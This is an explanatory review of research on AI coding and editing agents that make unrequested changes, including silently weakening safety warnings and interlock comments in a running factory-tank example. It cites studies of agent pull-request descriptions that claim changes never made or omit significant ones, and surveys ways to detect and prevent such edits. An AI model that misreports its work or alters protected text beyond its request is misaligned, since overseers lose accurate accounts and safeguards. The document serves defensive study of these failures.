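Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, or roughly 20 unneeded token changes per 100 tokens. With an added request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average fell to 0.131, and the models fixed slightly more of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the request, so a model can fix bugs without over-editing.

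Harder bugs didn't always lead to a larger excess. Among the bug types that caused the most over-editing, models had the highest fix rate, 87%, on bugs in slice bounds, which select part of a list. Those repairs also had the largest excess, at 0.353. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small error makes models treat the surrounding code as suspect. If an agent reacted similarly to a typing error in the tank's start line, it could rework the whole interlock.

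When three programmers compared pairs of repairs, the majority agreed with the measure in 97% of decided cases, judging the repair with less excess to be more faithful to the original. But the functions averaged only about ten lines, and real projects rarely have a known smallest repair.

### Reverting each change and running the tests again

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studies larger projects by testing whether each part of a patch was necessary. It uses 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects.

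The method has four steps:

1. Divide the agent's patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines.
2. Put one block back to its original text and leave the rest of the patch in place.
3. Run the task's tests. If one fails, the block was needed. If they all pass, it counts as unneeded.
4. Restore the block and repeat with the next one.

In an example from the paper, a function that reads dates should return nothing when it receives an empty string, but it raises an error. An agent's patch fixes the error, adds an extra input check and a line of debug logging, and renames a variable. A test fails only when the fix is removed, so only one of the patch's four blocks was needed.

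On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer who fixed the same fault, but 1.09 times as many outside test files. The first ratio makes the agents look worse than they were, because tests made up 61% of the unneeded or ungraded edits and documentation 13%, and many reviewers would welcome both.

Goel and colleagues found that, on average, about 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded. The developers' patches did no better under the same grading. On DeepSWE, a set of longer programming tasks, roughly 80% of agents' code blocks and 79% of developers' were needed.

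Tests don't cover everything a program does, so a block can be useful even if no test fails without it. Goel and colleagues had a language model write extra calls to the changed code, then compared the results from the full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's version. Under this stricter check, a block that can be removed without making a test fail still counts as needed if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

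| A code block counts as needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails without it | 88.7% | 86.4% |
| A test fails, or it changes behaviour as the developer's patch does | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| A test fails, or it changes behaviour in any way | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Under the stricter check, agents go from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers to 4.5 behind. This is partly because a developer's block that changes behaviour always matches the developer's patch, which it is part of, while an agent's block has to match somebody else's solution. The check reclassified 84% of the developers' apparently unneeded blocks as needed, but only 35% of the agents'. When any change in behaviour counts, agents are slightly ahead again.

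The reversal therefore occurs because agents more often make the program do something that the developer's version doesn't, such as raising an error on an input that nobody mentioned. It isn't a sign that they write more dead code. Such an addition may be a reasonable precaution in a web application, but an unrequested change in a controller's behaviour changes what the machine does, so the stricter comparison is more relevant to the tank.

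A model's success rate was also a poor predictor of how much unneeded code it left in its patches. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the SWE-bench tasks, but Gemini left about 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task. Asking models to review their own patches, or removing blocks automatically, reduced the unneeded code but also broke some working fixes.

### Code that agents fail to delete

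Agents also make the opposite mistake of keeping code that should be deleted. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, examined patches from five leading systems on SWE-bench tasks that all five had solved. On average, the systems left in place 28% to 35% of the lines that human developers had removed. For more than 92% of those lines, the systems edited the right file but did not remove the line.

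In 29% of passing patches, the agent kept the old logic and added a condition or a bypass around it. Such patches can pass because tests rarely check whether old code was removed. For 34 tasks in which deletion was a large part of the developer's fix, the researchers added a check that failed if a chosen piece of old code remained. With this check, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. The check assumed that the developer was right to delete the code, so it may have rejected some valid patches that kept it.

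This habit can make a patch longer, because the agent adds a new path and keeps the old one. The habit could also be dangerous in control code. Suppose the factory replaces the hatch switch with a new sensor and asks an agent to remove the old switch from the program. The agent makes the new sensor the main check but keeps the old switch as a fallback. If an electrician has left a wire bridging the old switch's terminals, the program will always read that switch as closed. If the new sensor then failed, the agitator could start with the hatch open.

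Ebrahimi and colleagues built 200 tasks that required only deletions, to test whether agents simply fail to notice what to delete. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 74%, and the weakest model in 18%. When given the exact lines to delete, GPT-5.6 Sol improved only to 80.5%, because it often deleted too much or added code. With the same help, Opus 4.8 reached nearly 98% on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

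Deletion avoidance might make an agent less likely to remove the tank's hatch check on its own initiative. But it offers little protection if somebody asks the agent to remove duplicates, and an agent that deletes beyond the specified lines could also remove a neighbouring check or comment. The study concerns working code, and agents may treat comments differently.

### Descriptions that don't match the change

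A reviewer who can't read every line relies on the agent's account of what it did. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits with a written description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 406, or 1.7%, had descriptions seriously inconsistent with the code.

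The researchers scored each description with simple rules based on its length relative to the amount of code changed, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the type of task. In a sample of 600 that people had labelled, 74% of the descriptions flagged by the rules were misleading, but the rules flagged only 55% of the misleading ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, about 2.4% of its descriptions would be misleading. This is only a rough correction, because the sample was not a simple random one.

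Two annotators also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by type. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming a change the agent hadn't made. Another 22% left out significant changes, which is closer to a silent semantic change. Among refactoring requests, leaving out changes was the most common fault, at about 40%.

Project maintainers accepted 28% of the 406 pull requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, though it doesn't prove that the descriptions caused the rejections. Many of the mismatches were probably easy to spot. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and maintainers accepted only 3% of those.

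The refactoring of the tank's code would be much harder to catch. "Simplified the agitator start logic, with no change in behaviour" is a suitable length, fits the task and is true of the code. The rules would not flag it, although it does not mention that the comment was shortened.

### Why these studies barely measure lost comments

Changing only a comment can't make a test fail unless the test reads comments. The over-editing studies therefore exclude comments. Zhu and colleagues remove them before measuring the size of an edit, so a repair that deletes every comment in a function gets the same score as an otherwise identical one that keeps them all.

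Goel and colleagues put changes that affect only comments or formatting in a separate class, outside their main measure. This class made up 5% of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, but that figure combines new comments, deleted comments and altered spacing.

Their method can count a lost comment as part of a necessary change. Suppose an agent repairs a fault in the tank's start line and shortens the comment directly above it. The edits are adjacent, so the method treats them as one block. Reverting the block restores the full comment but also the fault, so a test fails and the method marks the whole block as necessary.

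No published study appears to measure how often coding agents delete or weaken comments that nobody asked them to change. None appears to test AI edits to interlock comments or safety logic in industrial controllers either. The rates for unneeded code don't show how agents treat comments, because an agent that is careful with code could still be careless with comments, or the reverse.

Some evidence suggests that recorded reasons help the next editor. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) concerns the files of standing instructions that programmers write for coding agents, which tend to grow much as factory procedures do. The researchers had an agent prune the files from 11 projects, with and without comments giving the likely reason for each instruction. They had language models judge how well the result met the projects' requirements.

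| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 111 | 42.1% |
| Pruned without comments | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92 | 44.2% |

When the agent could see the reasons, it removed nearly three times as many instructions and did less harm. The researchers had reconstructed the comments afterwards, and they ran the experiment once, on instructions rather than control code. Still, the result fits the tank example, in which the second editor needed to know why the program checked the hatch twice. Researchers could test this directly by giving editors the tank's program with either the full or the short comment, asking them to remove redundant checks, and counting how often they keep the hatch check.

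Work on agents for industrial controllers has concentrated on writing and deploying code. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that takes in information about a particular plant and keeps the engineer in control of every step with real-world effects. That information could help the assistant recognise why an interlock exists. But shortening a comment doesn't immediately affect the machine, so a rule that covers only steps with real-world effects might let the assistant do it without asking.

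## How well silent changes can be detected

If an agent shortens an interlock comment without asking, somebody has to find the change afterwards. A checksum can prove that the passage changed, but judging whether the change matters takes a person who knows the tank, and that person may never notice it.

Every method described here works by comparison, so the factory needs a copy of the approved text that the agent can't edit. If the agent weakened the warning two weeks ago and the supervisor compares today's file with last week's, no method will detect that change.

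### A hash of each protected passage

A hash function reduces a text to a short value, much as a safety controller's checksum does for a project. SHA-256, a common one, always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. The same bytes always give the same value, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. A check works like this:

1. When the safety manager approves a passage, a program gives it an identifier, computes its hash and stores both out of the agent's reach.
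2. After an edit, the program looks up each identifier in the new file and hashes the passage again.
3. If a value differs or a passage is missing, the program reports it.

Two different texts have about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of sharing a hash by accident, so a match effectively proves that the passage is intact. In the tidied tank procedure, all four passages fail this check.

An extra space would also cause a failure. That is right for the controller extract but wrong for the hazard label, where only the words have to match. For the label, the program should replace every run of spaces and line breaks with one space before hashing, but leave capitals unchanged.

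A hash mismatch doesn't show what changed, and a match shows only that the passage itself is intact. An agent could keep every word of the lockout warning and add below it, "For jobs under five minutes, the stop button is sufficient." It could also move the warning to an appendix headed "Superseded instructions". Hashing the whole section, including its headings, would catch both changes.

### Comparing the two texts word by word

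A comparison program shows what changed. Many such programs look for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both versions. Let L(*i*, *j*) be the length of that sequence for the first *i* words of the old text and the first *j* words of the new one, with L = 0 if either is empty. Then

L(*i*, *j*) = L(*i*−1, *j*−1) + 1 if old word *i* and new word *j* are the same, and otherwise the larger of L(*i*−1, *j*) and L(*i*, *j*−1).

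The program fills in a table of these values and works backwards through it to recover the sequence. It then marks words in the old text that are outside the sequence as deletions and words in the new text that are outside it as insertions.

Ten of the 11 words in the tank's test requirement are unchanged. The program marks "shall" as deleted and "should" as inserted. The controller comment shrinks from 16 words to four, which stay in their original order, so the program marks the other 12 as deleted, including the whole sentence about someone being inside the tank.

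A comparison of this kind shows every changed word if it uses the right original, but it marks a changed comma and a lost safeguard in the same way. When an AI system has been asked to "tidy the language", nearly every line is marked. Programmers have the same problem, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites evidence that irrelevant changes make reviewers more likely to miss critical ones.

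If all those marks are reduced to a single similarity score, a version that changes the meaning can score higher than one that preserves it. The version with "should" shares 10 of its 11 words, in order, with the original, or 91%. "Every 12 months, the tank shall be tested at 8.5 bar" means the same as the original but shares only 8 words in order, or 73%.

Laban and colleagues tested whether general-purpose scores could replace the field-specific scoring programs in DELEGATE-52. They focused on about 4,600 results in which the new document was within 20% of the original's length, because any method can detect that half a file is missing. On these, edit distance, a score based on the longest shared word sequence, and one embedding model each had a rank correlation of about 0.40 with the field-specific score. Squaring the correlation shows that each explained about 16% of the variation. GPT-5.4,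 used as a judge, had the highest correlation at 0.47, which explains 22%.

Edit distance lowered scores for harmless rewording, while embeddings and LLM judges gave overly high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious mistakes. The researchers compared these scores with results from their own programs rather than with human opinion, so faults in those programs may account for some of the disagreement.

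### Rules for numbers, conditions and obligation words

A program can sort the differences by looking for words and numbers that tend to matter in instructions. It needs lists of negations ("not", "never", "without"), conditions ("if", "unless", "before", "after") and obligation words ("shall", "must", "should", "may", "can"), and a pattern for numbers with their units. It extracts these from the old and new versions of each passage, converts the units to a common form, and reports any item that appears in only one version.

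| Passage | Items lost | Items added | Changes the rules miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockout warning | "not" | None | The lock, the isolator and the word "WARNING" |
| Test requirement | "shall" | "should" | None |
| Hazard label | None | "can" | "severe" became "serious" |
| Controller comment | "must", "not", "unless", "may" | None | The person in the tank |

The rules flag all four passages, but they catch the lockout warning only by luck, because the sentence about the stop button lost its "not". If the agent had kept that sentence and removed only the mention of the lock, the two lists would have matched. A factory should therefore add its own terms, such as "lock" and "isolator".

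Word lists also don't capture word order. "Close valve 3 before valve 5" and "Close valve 5 before valve 3" produce identical lists. Comparing the lists raises a false alarm when "does not isolate the motor" is rewritten as "leaves the motor live".

In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested a more elaborate set of rules on 1,500 pairs of sentences, each made up of a sentence adapted from a scientific paper and a restatement of it. The checker had to label each restatement as faithful or as having one of four errors: the wrong kind of unit, a value wrong by a factor of ten or more, a changed relation, or an unsupported addition. Changing "higher" to "lower" counts as a changed relation, as does changing 24 hours to 48.

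The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*), the share of a checker's verdicts that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of cases it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Checker | Average over all classes | Tenfold errors | Changed relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's rules | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| MiniCheck, the best ready-made neural fact-checker | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Small model trained for this task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
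| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The rules beat the ready-made fact-checkers on tenfold errors because they do the arithmetic. The comparison is a little unfair, though, since such checkers normally report only whether a source supports a claim, and this test also required them to identify the type of error. Language models supplied the reference answers, which may inflate the large models' scores in the table. A person agreed with 94% of those answers in a sample of 50.

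Zhang's tenfold threshold would miss a change in the tank's test pressure from 8.5 to 9.5 bar, which could matter a great deal. A factory's rule should flag any value that differs from the old one after unit conversion.

### Parsing instructions into fields

A parser goes further than a word list by recording what each item refers to. For the test requirement, the result might look like this:

| Field | Before | After |
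|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Tank | Tank |
| Obligation | Shall | Should |
| Action | Test | Test |
| Pressure | 8.5 bar | 8.5 bar |
| Interval | 12 months | 12 months |
| Condition | None | None |

A program then compares the fields one by one. Reordering the sentence doesn't change the fields, but swapping valves 3 and 5 does, because "first valve" and "second valve" are separate fields. If the requirement had included a relief-valve inspection and the agent had dropped it, the condition field would be empty in the new version.

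DELEGATE-52 uses parsers of this sort. Its recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, compares each group, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. A weighted average suits a benchmark, but in a safety check it would let a perfect parts list make up for a missing step, so the factory should stop the release on any mismatch.

A parser can't detect a change to information it has no field for. A parser that records only the start condition of an interlock would accept the shortened controller comment, which still mentions the hatch switch. Free-flowing prose is also hard to parse, so the method suits procedures that already follow a fixed pattern.

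Using a language model as the parser avoids writing all those programs but introduces a new source of error. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma 4 turn each document in a pair into a list of entries, each with a subject, relation and object. A program then scored how many entries matched exactly. Identical documents should have scored 100 but averaged 58. One such pair, about the christening of a ship, scored 33 because Gemma called the ship "the half-built sloop" in one pass and "Stork" in the other.

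This noise was almost large enough to hide real changes. A pair with one altered sentence scored higher than an identical pair of the same length 37% to 41% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean the alteration had no effect. Less randomness or more lenient matching might help, though the researchers didn't test either. Anyone who plans to use a model this way should first run it on two copies of the same procedure.

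### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two texts mean the same if each entails the other. An entailment model estimates whether text *A* entails text *B* and gives a score, e(*A*, *B*), between 0 and 1. To check an edit, a program computes e(old, new) and e(new, old) and passes the edit only if both exceed a threshold such as 0.9.

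If the old text implies the new text but not the reverse, the agent's edit has dropped or weakened something. If only the new text implies the old, the edit has added or strengthened something.

The old lockout warning implies the new one, because a technician who has locked the isolator in the off position has also made sure that the agitator is off. The new warning doesn't imply the old one, because it leaves out the lock. The old test requirement and hazard label also imply their new versions but not the reverse, since what "shall" happen presumably also "should", and what causes burns can cause them. "Agitator start: hatch switch" is hardly a statement, so there is little in it for an entailment model to evaluate.

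Lawyers can use the same idea on contracts. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes splitting a template clause into its key concepts and checking whether the contract implies each one, then doing the reverse to find additions. Splitting should also help with long warnings, because the mention of the lock would be checked separately from the rest.

The models make mistakes on the kinds of edit that matter here. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that BERT-large, an older model, correctly classified between 50% and 68% of sentence pairs with an added "not" across three collections. Extra training raised the score to 79% on one collection but added less than three points on the other two.

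*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an entailment model sometimes matched words instead of meaning. It could also treat an expected event as one that had happened, such as the cold weather in the phrase "anticipated cold weather on his trip". A model that makes this second error might accept "The valve has been inspected" as an accurate paraphrase of "The valve is due for inspection".

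Changed numbers cause similar problems. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a fact-checking model trained only on unaltered claims lost 83% to 90% of its accuracy when the researchers made numbers negative or masked them. Larger models trained on every kind of alteration in the test reached accuracies in the mid to high nineties. But when the researchers left one kind out of the training, accuracy on that kind fell by 24 to 80 percentage points in three cases. A checker trained only on altered pressures may therefore fail on altered intervals.

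Models can also reject texts that mean the same thing. Zhang's small trained model accepted only 36.5% of correct restatements that used different units, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C. Training on examples of such conversions raised this to 98.2%. Zhang's rules, which include a unit converter, accepted 48%. The factory avoids this problem if its policy is to keep units unchanged, because any change of unit should then be flagged.

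*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short correct answers with long ones, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence saying that Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* and published it in 1859. Across 1,000 such pairs, the average entailment score was 0.29. The researchers count this as an error, since both answers are right. But this sensitivity to added facts is useful for safety text, because a reviewer would want to know if an edited procedure included a date that wasn't in the original.

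### An LLM judge

An LLM judge receives both versions and a question about them. It can use context that the other methods ignore, and in Zhang's test the large models were the best checkers by a clear margin. For the tank, a sensible request would be to list everything a technician must do, must not do or must know about a danger in one version but not the other. A strong model would probably find the lock, the weakened "shall" and the person in the tank, though nobody has published such a test.

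A judge's answer can depend on which text comes first, so in the certainty experiments Belem and colleagues asked twice, with the order reversed, and treated the pair as a tie if the two answers were opposite. A safety check should send such a pair to a person instead, because opposite answers aren't evidence that nothing changed.

Belem and colleagues compared their judge with 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rank the pairs identically and 0 if they are unrelated. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the human consensus, while the average annotator's correlated at 0.34 with the consensus of the others. The annotators agreed only weakly about certainty, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the consensus itself was unclear. The result also doesn't show what share of real shifts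 the judge would catch.

Older tools that scored each text separately did worse because they gave nearly everything a high certainty score, so the scores couldn't show a shift. A judge should therefore see the two versions side by side.

The wording of the question also matters. Aksoy and colleagues asked seven models to rate, from 0 to 100, the similarity of two documents that differed in only one sentence. A sentence and its negation on their own scored between 18 and 52, depending on the model. When the negated sentence was in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, compared with 16% for the older GPT-4o. A company that used GPT-5.6 Sol and approved every document scoring 90 or more would miss almost every reversed instruction.

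GPT-5.6 Sol may well have detected the change, but its task was to assess how similar the documents were, and 18 of the 19 sentences were identical. Comparing one passage at a time and asking what changed solves this problem.

All seven models penalised negation most and a swap of "and" for "or" least. Under one scoring guide, Gemma rated 75% of the pairs with this swap as completely equivalent. Yet the swap would make "Lock the isolator and attach the tag" much less safe, because a worker could follow the instruction by doing only one of the two steps.

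The heavy penalty for negation may be partly due to the study's design, because the researchers always inserted the word "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that when a question that models had answered correctly was negated, they changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases. A judge may therefore notice an added "not" more easily than a reversal without one, such as "Leave the isolator unlocked".

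Giving the judge examples can help. *NumPert* (2025) found that one worked example of each kind of altered number substantially improved language models' fact-checking.

#### How many planted errors judges catch

*Better Call CLAUSE* gave four models both the original and an altered contract and asked whether there were any discrepancies. On the larger of its two collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes for at least 90% of the altered contracts but also for nearly all the unaltered ones, so its overall accuracy was no better than chance. The models are old, and the question was loose, since a real contract can contain discrepancies that nobody planted.

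Newer judges do better on narrower tasks. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), two judges checked small edits to reviews and rejected 84% of the edits that human readers considered failures.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the altered papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. The systems didn't have the original papers; a simple text comparison with the originals would have shown every deletion immediately. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so we don't know how many would result from combining the systems' findings.

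Having the agent check its own work takes less effort. Goel and colleagues asked coding agents to justify each block of their patches and drop any they couldn't justify. The agents found 36% of the unneeded code, and 66% of what they dropped was unneeded. Removing blocks whenever the available tests still passed found 67% of the unneeded code, but only 46% of the removals were right. Unneeded code differs from weakened wording, but these figures are a reason not to rely on an agent's assurance that it changed nothing important.

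A judge's verdict can also contradict its comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 faulty patches at its high-effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews its comments identified the fault. It may have treated the fault as outside the request. The factory should have its software forward every concern the judge lists, whatever the verdict.

### Human review of a marked-up draft

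Someone who knows the tank can see from a marked-up draft why the lock matters, which none of the automatic methods can guarantee. But they may miss the change from "shall" to "should" because it is one small mark among dozens.

No published experiment appears to measure how often people miss silent changes in marked-up safety procedures. The nearest evidence comes from proofreading and medicine.

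Shafto (2015), in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, gave 48 people passages of about 350 words, each with 24 planted errors. Participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning, such as "many" and "few" being swapped. When bold italics marked the errors, overall accuracy rose from 59% to 83%.

Marking changes should therefore help. A reviewer who can see the old wording also has an easier job than Shafto's readers, who had to work out the correction for themselves. But the gain may be smaller than in Shafto's experiment, where every mark pointed to a real error, because most of the marked changes in a tidied procedure are harmless.

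*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. This is a good reason to show reviewers the deletions in markup instead of giving them a clean copy.

Reviewers' experience may also affect whether they catch errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. This was a single error, so it is weak evidence of how often doctors miss such errors.

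Second checks are not always independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites a hospital study in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A second engineer should therefore read the markup before seeing the first engineer's comments or the agent's summary.

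Independent reviewers can still disagree, as the three pharmacists did over GPT-4's drug guidelines, which is a reason to investigate any change that even one reviewer questions.

### When altered passages are rare

A checker that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose a factory has 1,000 passages, and an agent has changed the meaning of ten. The checker has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the altered passages, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it does not flag 95% of the unaltered ones.

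It will catch nine of the ten. It will also flag 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Of 59 flags, only nine are real. In general, if *p* is the share of passages with a changed meaning, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are real is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

| Specificity | Real changes flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
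| 95% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 99% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 9 | About 1 | 90% |

The check in the first row may still be worth using. Reviewing the 59 flagged passages at two minutes each takes an engineer about two hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. But the engineer may assume that unflagged passages are safe and so miss the tenth altered passage.

Comparing the texts exactly before using the checker can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the agent reworded only 100 of the passages. The comparison proves that the other 900 are unchanged, so the checker judges only the ten harmful changes and 90 harmless ones. With the same error rates, it catches nine of the harmful changes and raises four or five false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags mark harmful changes.

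That is optimistic, because untouched passages are easier to judge correctly. If all 50 false alarms in the first calculation came from the 90 harmless rewordings, the checker's specificity on reworded text would be 45%. A supplier can make a checker look good by testing it mostly on unchanged text, so a buyer should ask what the test contained.

Reviewers can also decide not to look when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI drafts against company accounts. It could look up nine lines, and its instructions specified that each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking all nine lines would take 27 minutes, compared with 600 minutes for a missed error, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

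In 96% of reviews, the model looked up either every line or none, switching from none to all as the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%. It caught every error with nine lookups, 48% with three, and none without lookups. Given the same figures for effort and harm, it would probably not have checked a batch in which 1% of drafts were wrong. If a missed error wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, checking every line would be worthwhile at error rates above 0.045%. Anyone who tells an AI reviewer to weigh its effort should therefore give it a realistic figure for the harm a missed error would cause.

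The 90% and 95% figures above are invented, but a factory can measure its own checker by planting known changes in copies of its procedures. If the checker finds all of 60 independent changes, its true miss rate for changes of that kind is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The test should also include harmless rewordings, to count false alarms.

### Which check suits which text

An exact comparison is the right check for protected text. Its flags are never false alarms, because an unapproved change breaks the rule even if the meaning stays the same. An LLM judge could only make the check worse, because it might accept "Can cause serious burns to the skin and eyes" as close enough to the hazard statement that the law prescribes.

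Exact comparison is a poor final test for text that the agent may reword, because it would flag all 100 reworded passages in the example to find the ten that matter. Checks on meaning are useful here, starting with those that take the least effort. Rules can pick out altered numbers and obligation words with very little computation, a judge can look for lost conditions and reasons, and an engineer can read whatever either of them flags. Using both the rules and the judge catches more changes than using one, as long as they don't miss the same ones, but it also adds their false alarms together.

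For the mixing tank, hashes can detect changes to the controller extract and the hazard label. The test requirement can go through the rules and then to the engineer. A few lines of code can detect changes to the lockout warning if the factory fixes its wording, but somebody who knows the tank has to read the result every time if the factory lets the agent improve it.

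## Ways to stop protected text from changing

A check after an edit finds damage that somebody then has to repair, but a factory can also try to prevent the damage. Instructions and training make a model less likely to change protected text but can't guarantee that it won't. Other safeguards use ordinary software to handle the protected words, so they can offer some guarantees, though these often cover less than a buyer might assume.

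| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to preserve the text | Nothing | The model changes it anyway |
| Training the model to make small edits | Nothing | The model makes a small but harmful edit |
| Accepting only patches | Text that no patch names stays the same | A patch names the protected text |
| Swapping passages for placeholders | Each restored passage has its approved words | The model drops or moves a placeholder |
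| Inserting warnings by reference | Every inserted warning matches the stored copy | The agent deletes a reference, or the stored copy is wrong |
| Locking passages | No accepted edit changes them | The agent writes to the file by another route |

### Instructions to preserve text

The supervisor could add "Leave every warning word for word" to the request. The model processes that instruction along with the document, which makes faithful copying more likely, but no software enforces it.

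In bug-fixing tests by Zhu and colleagues, asking models to preserve existing code reduced unneeded changes by about a third on average, and reduced them in all 50 combinations of model and settings. GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting nearly halved its unneeded changes, from 0.299 to 0.159, but still made more than the average model given the same request.

Instructions also failed to prevent most changes in certainty when models reworded prose. Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the text sounding equally certain. Averaged over five models, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% when models paraphrased them, and from 64% to 42% when models rewrote them as news.

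The instructions reduced the share of paraphrases that sounded more certain than the original from 27% to 19%, but they reduced the share that sounded less certain only from 24% to 21%.

Neither experiment asked a model to leave a marked passage unchanged. That is simpler than rewording a passage faithfully, so models would probably succeed more often. Nobody appears to have measured how often models leave marked passages unchanged in safety documents.

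### Training for small edits

Developers can also train a model to change less. Zhu and colleagues used 4,141 training examples, programs into which they had inserted bugs, to compare several ways of training a four-billion-parameter model. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the smallest repair. In reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 repairs for each program, and software gave each one a reward:

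*r* = 0.1 − *E* if the repair passed the tests, and −0.2 if it failed.

*E* is the excess, roughly the share of tokens changed unnecessarily. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored lower than a broken one.

| Training method | Familiar kinds of bug fixed | New kinds of bug fixed | General programming score (32.6 before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93% | 46% | 17.7 |
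| Reinforcement learning | 80% | 78% | 33.2 |

Supervised training seems to have taught the model to reverse particular bugs while weakening its general ability. Reinforcement learning taught the model to prefer small edits, and this preference carried over to new bugs, where excess editing averaged only 0.05. It also roughly halved excess editing on real bugs in Java, which was not in the training data, though the model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training.

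A reward based on the size of an edit does little to protect a single important word. Suppose an agent updates a figure in a 200-token procedure and also changes "shall" to "should". The unneeded change affects 1 token in 200, or 0.005 of the text, so the reward falls only from 0.1 to 0.095. To discourage that change, a developer would have to penalise changes to words that express obligation much more heavily than other changes.

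*HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight in training to the words that an edit should change. Its three-billion-parameter models made more accurate changes than earlier editing models. But the main scores compare only the edited parts of each text, so they are indirect evidence of whether the rest stayed unchanged.

### Patches that copy the rest

A patch changes only the text it specifies. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) describes a stricter version in which the model has to list the lines to keep. For a 40-line procedure, the model might write a short program that copies lines 1 to 20, adds a new line 21, and copies lines 22 to 40. Software then takes the copied lines directly from the original.

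With correct line numbers, this method reproduced the intended text in all 482 test cases. When Liu randomly shifted the numbers by up to one line, only 15% of the results matched the intended text. The method still copied words exactly, but from the wrong lines. In the tank procedure, stopping one line early could omit "The stop button does not isolate the motor" and leave every other sentence unchanged.

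Names identify a passage more reliably than line numbers or quoted text. In *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), agents named the function they wanted to change. Software found the function, replaced it, and rejected the edit if the result broke the rules of the programming language. With GPT-5-nano, the share of tasks that ended without any patch fell from 47% to 7%.

A factory could name its passages in the same way, so that "lockout-warning" still identifies the right text after line numbers change. However, a syntax check would not protect interlock comments, and an agent that replaces a whole function also rewrites any comments inside it.

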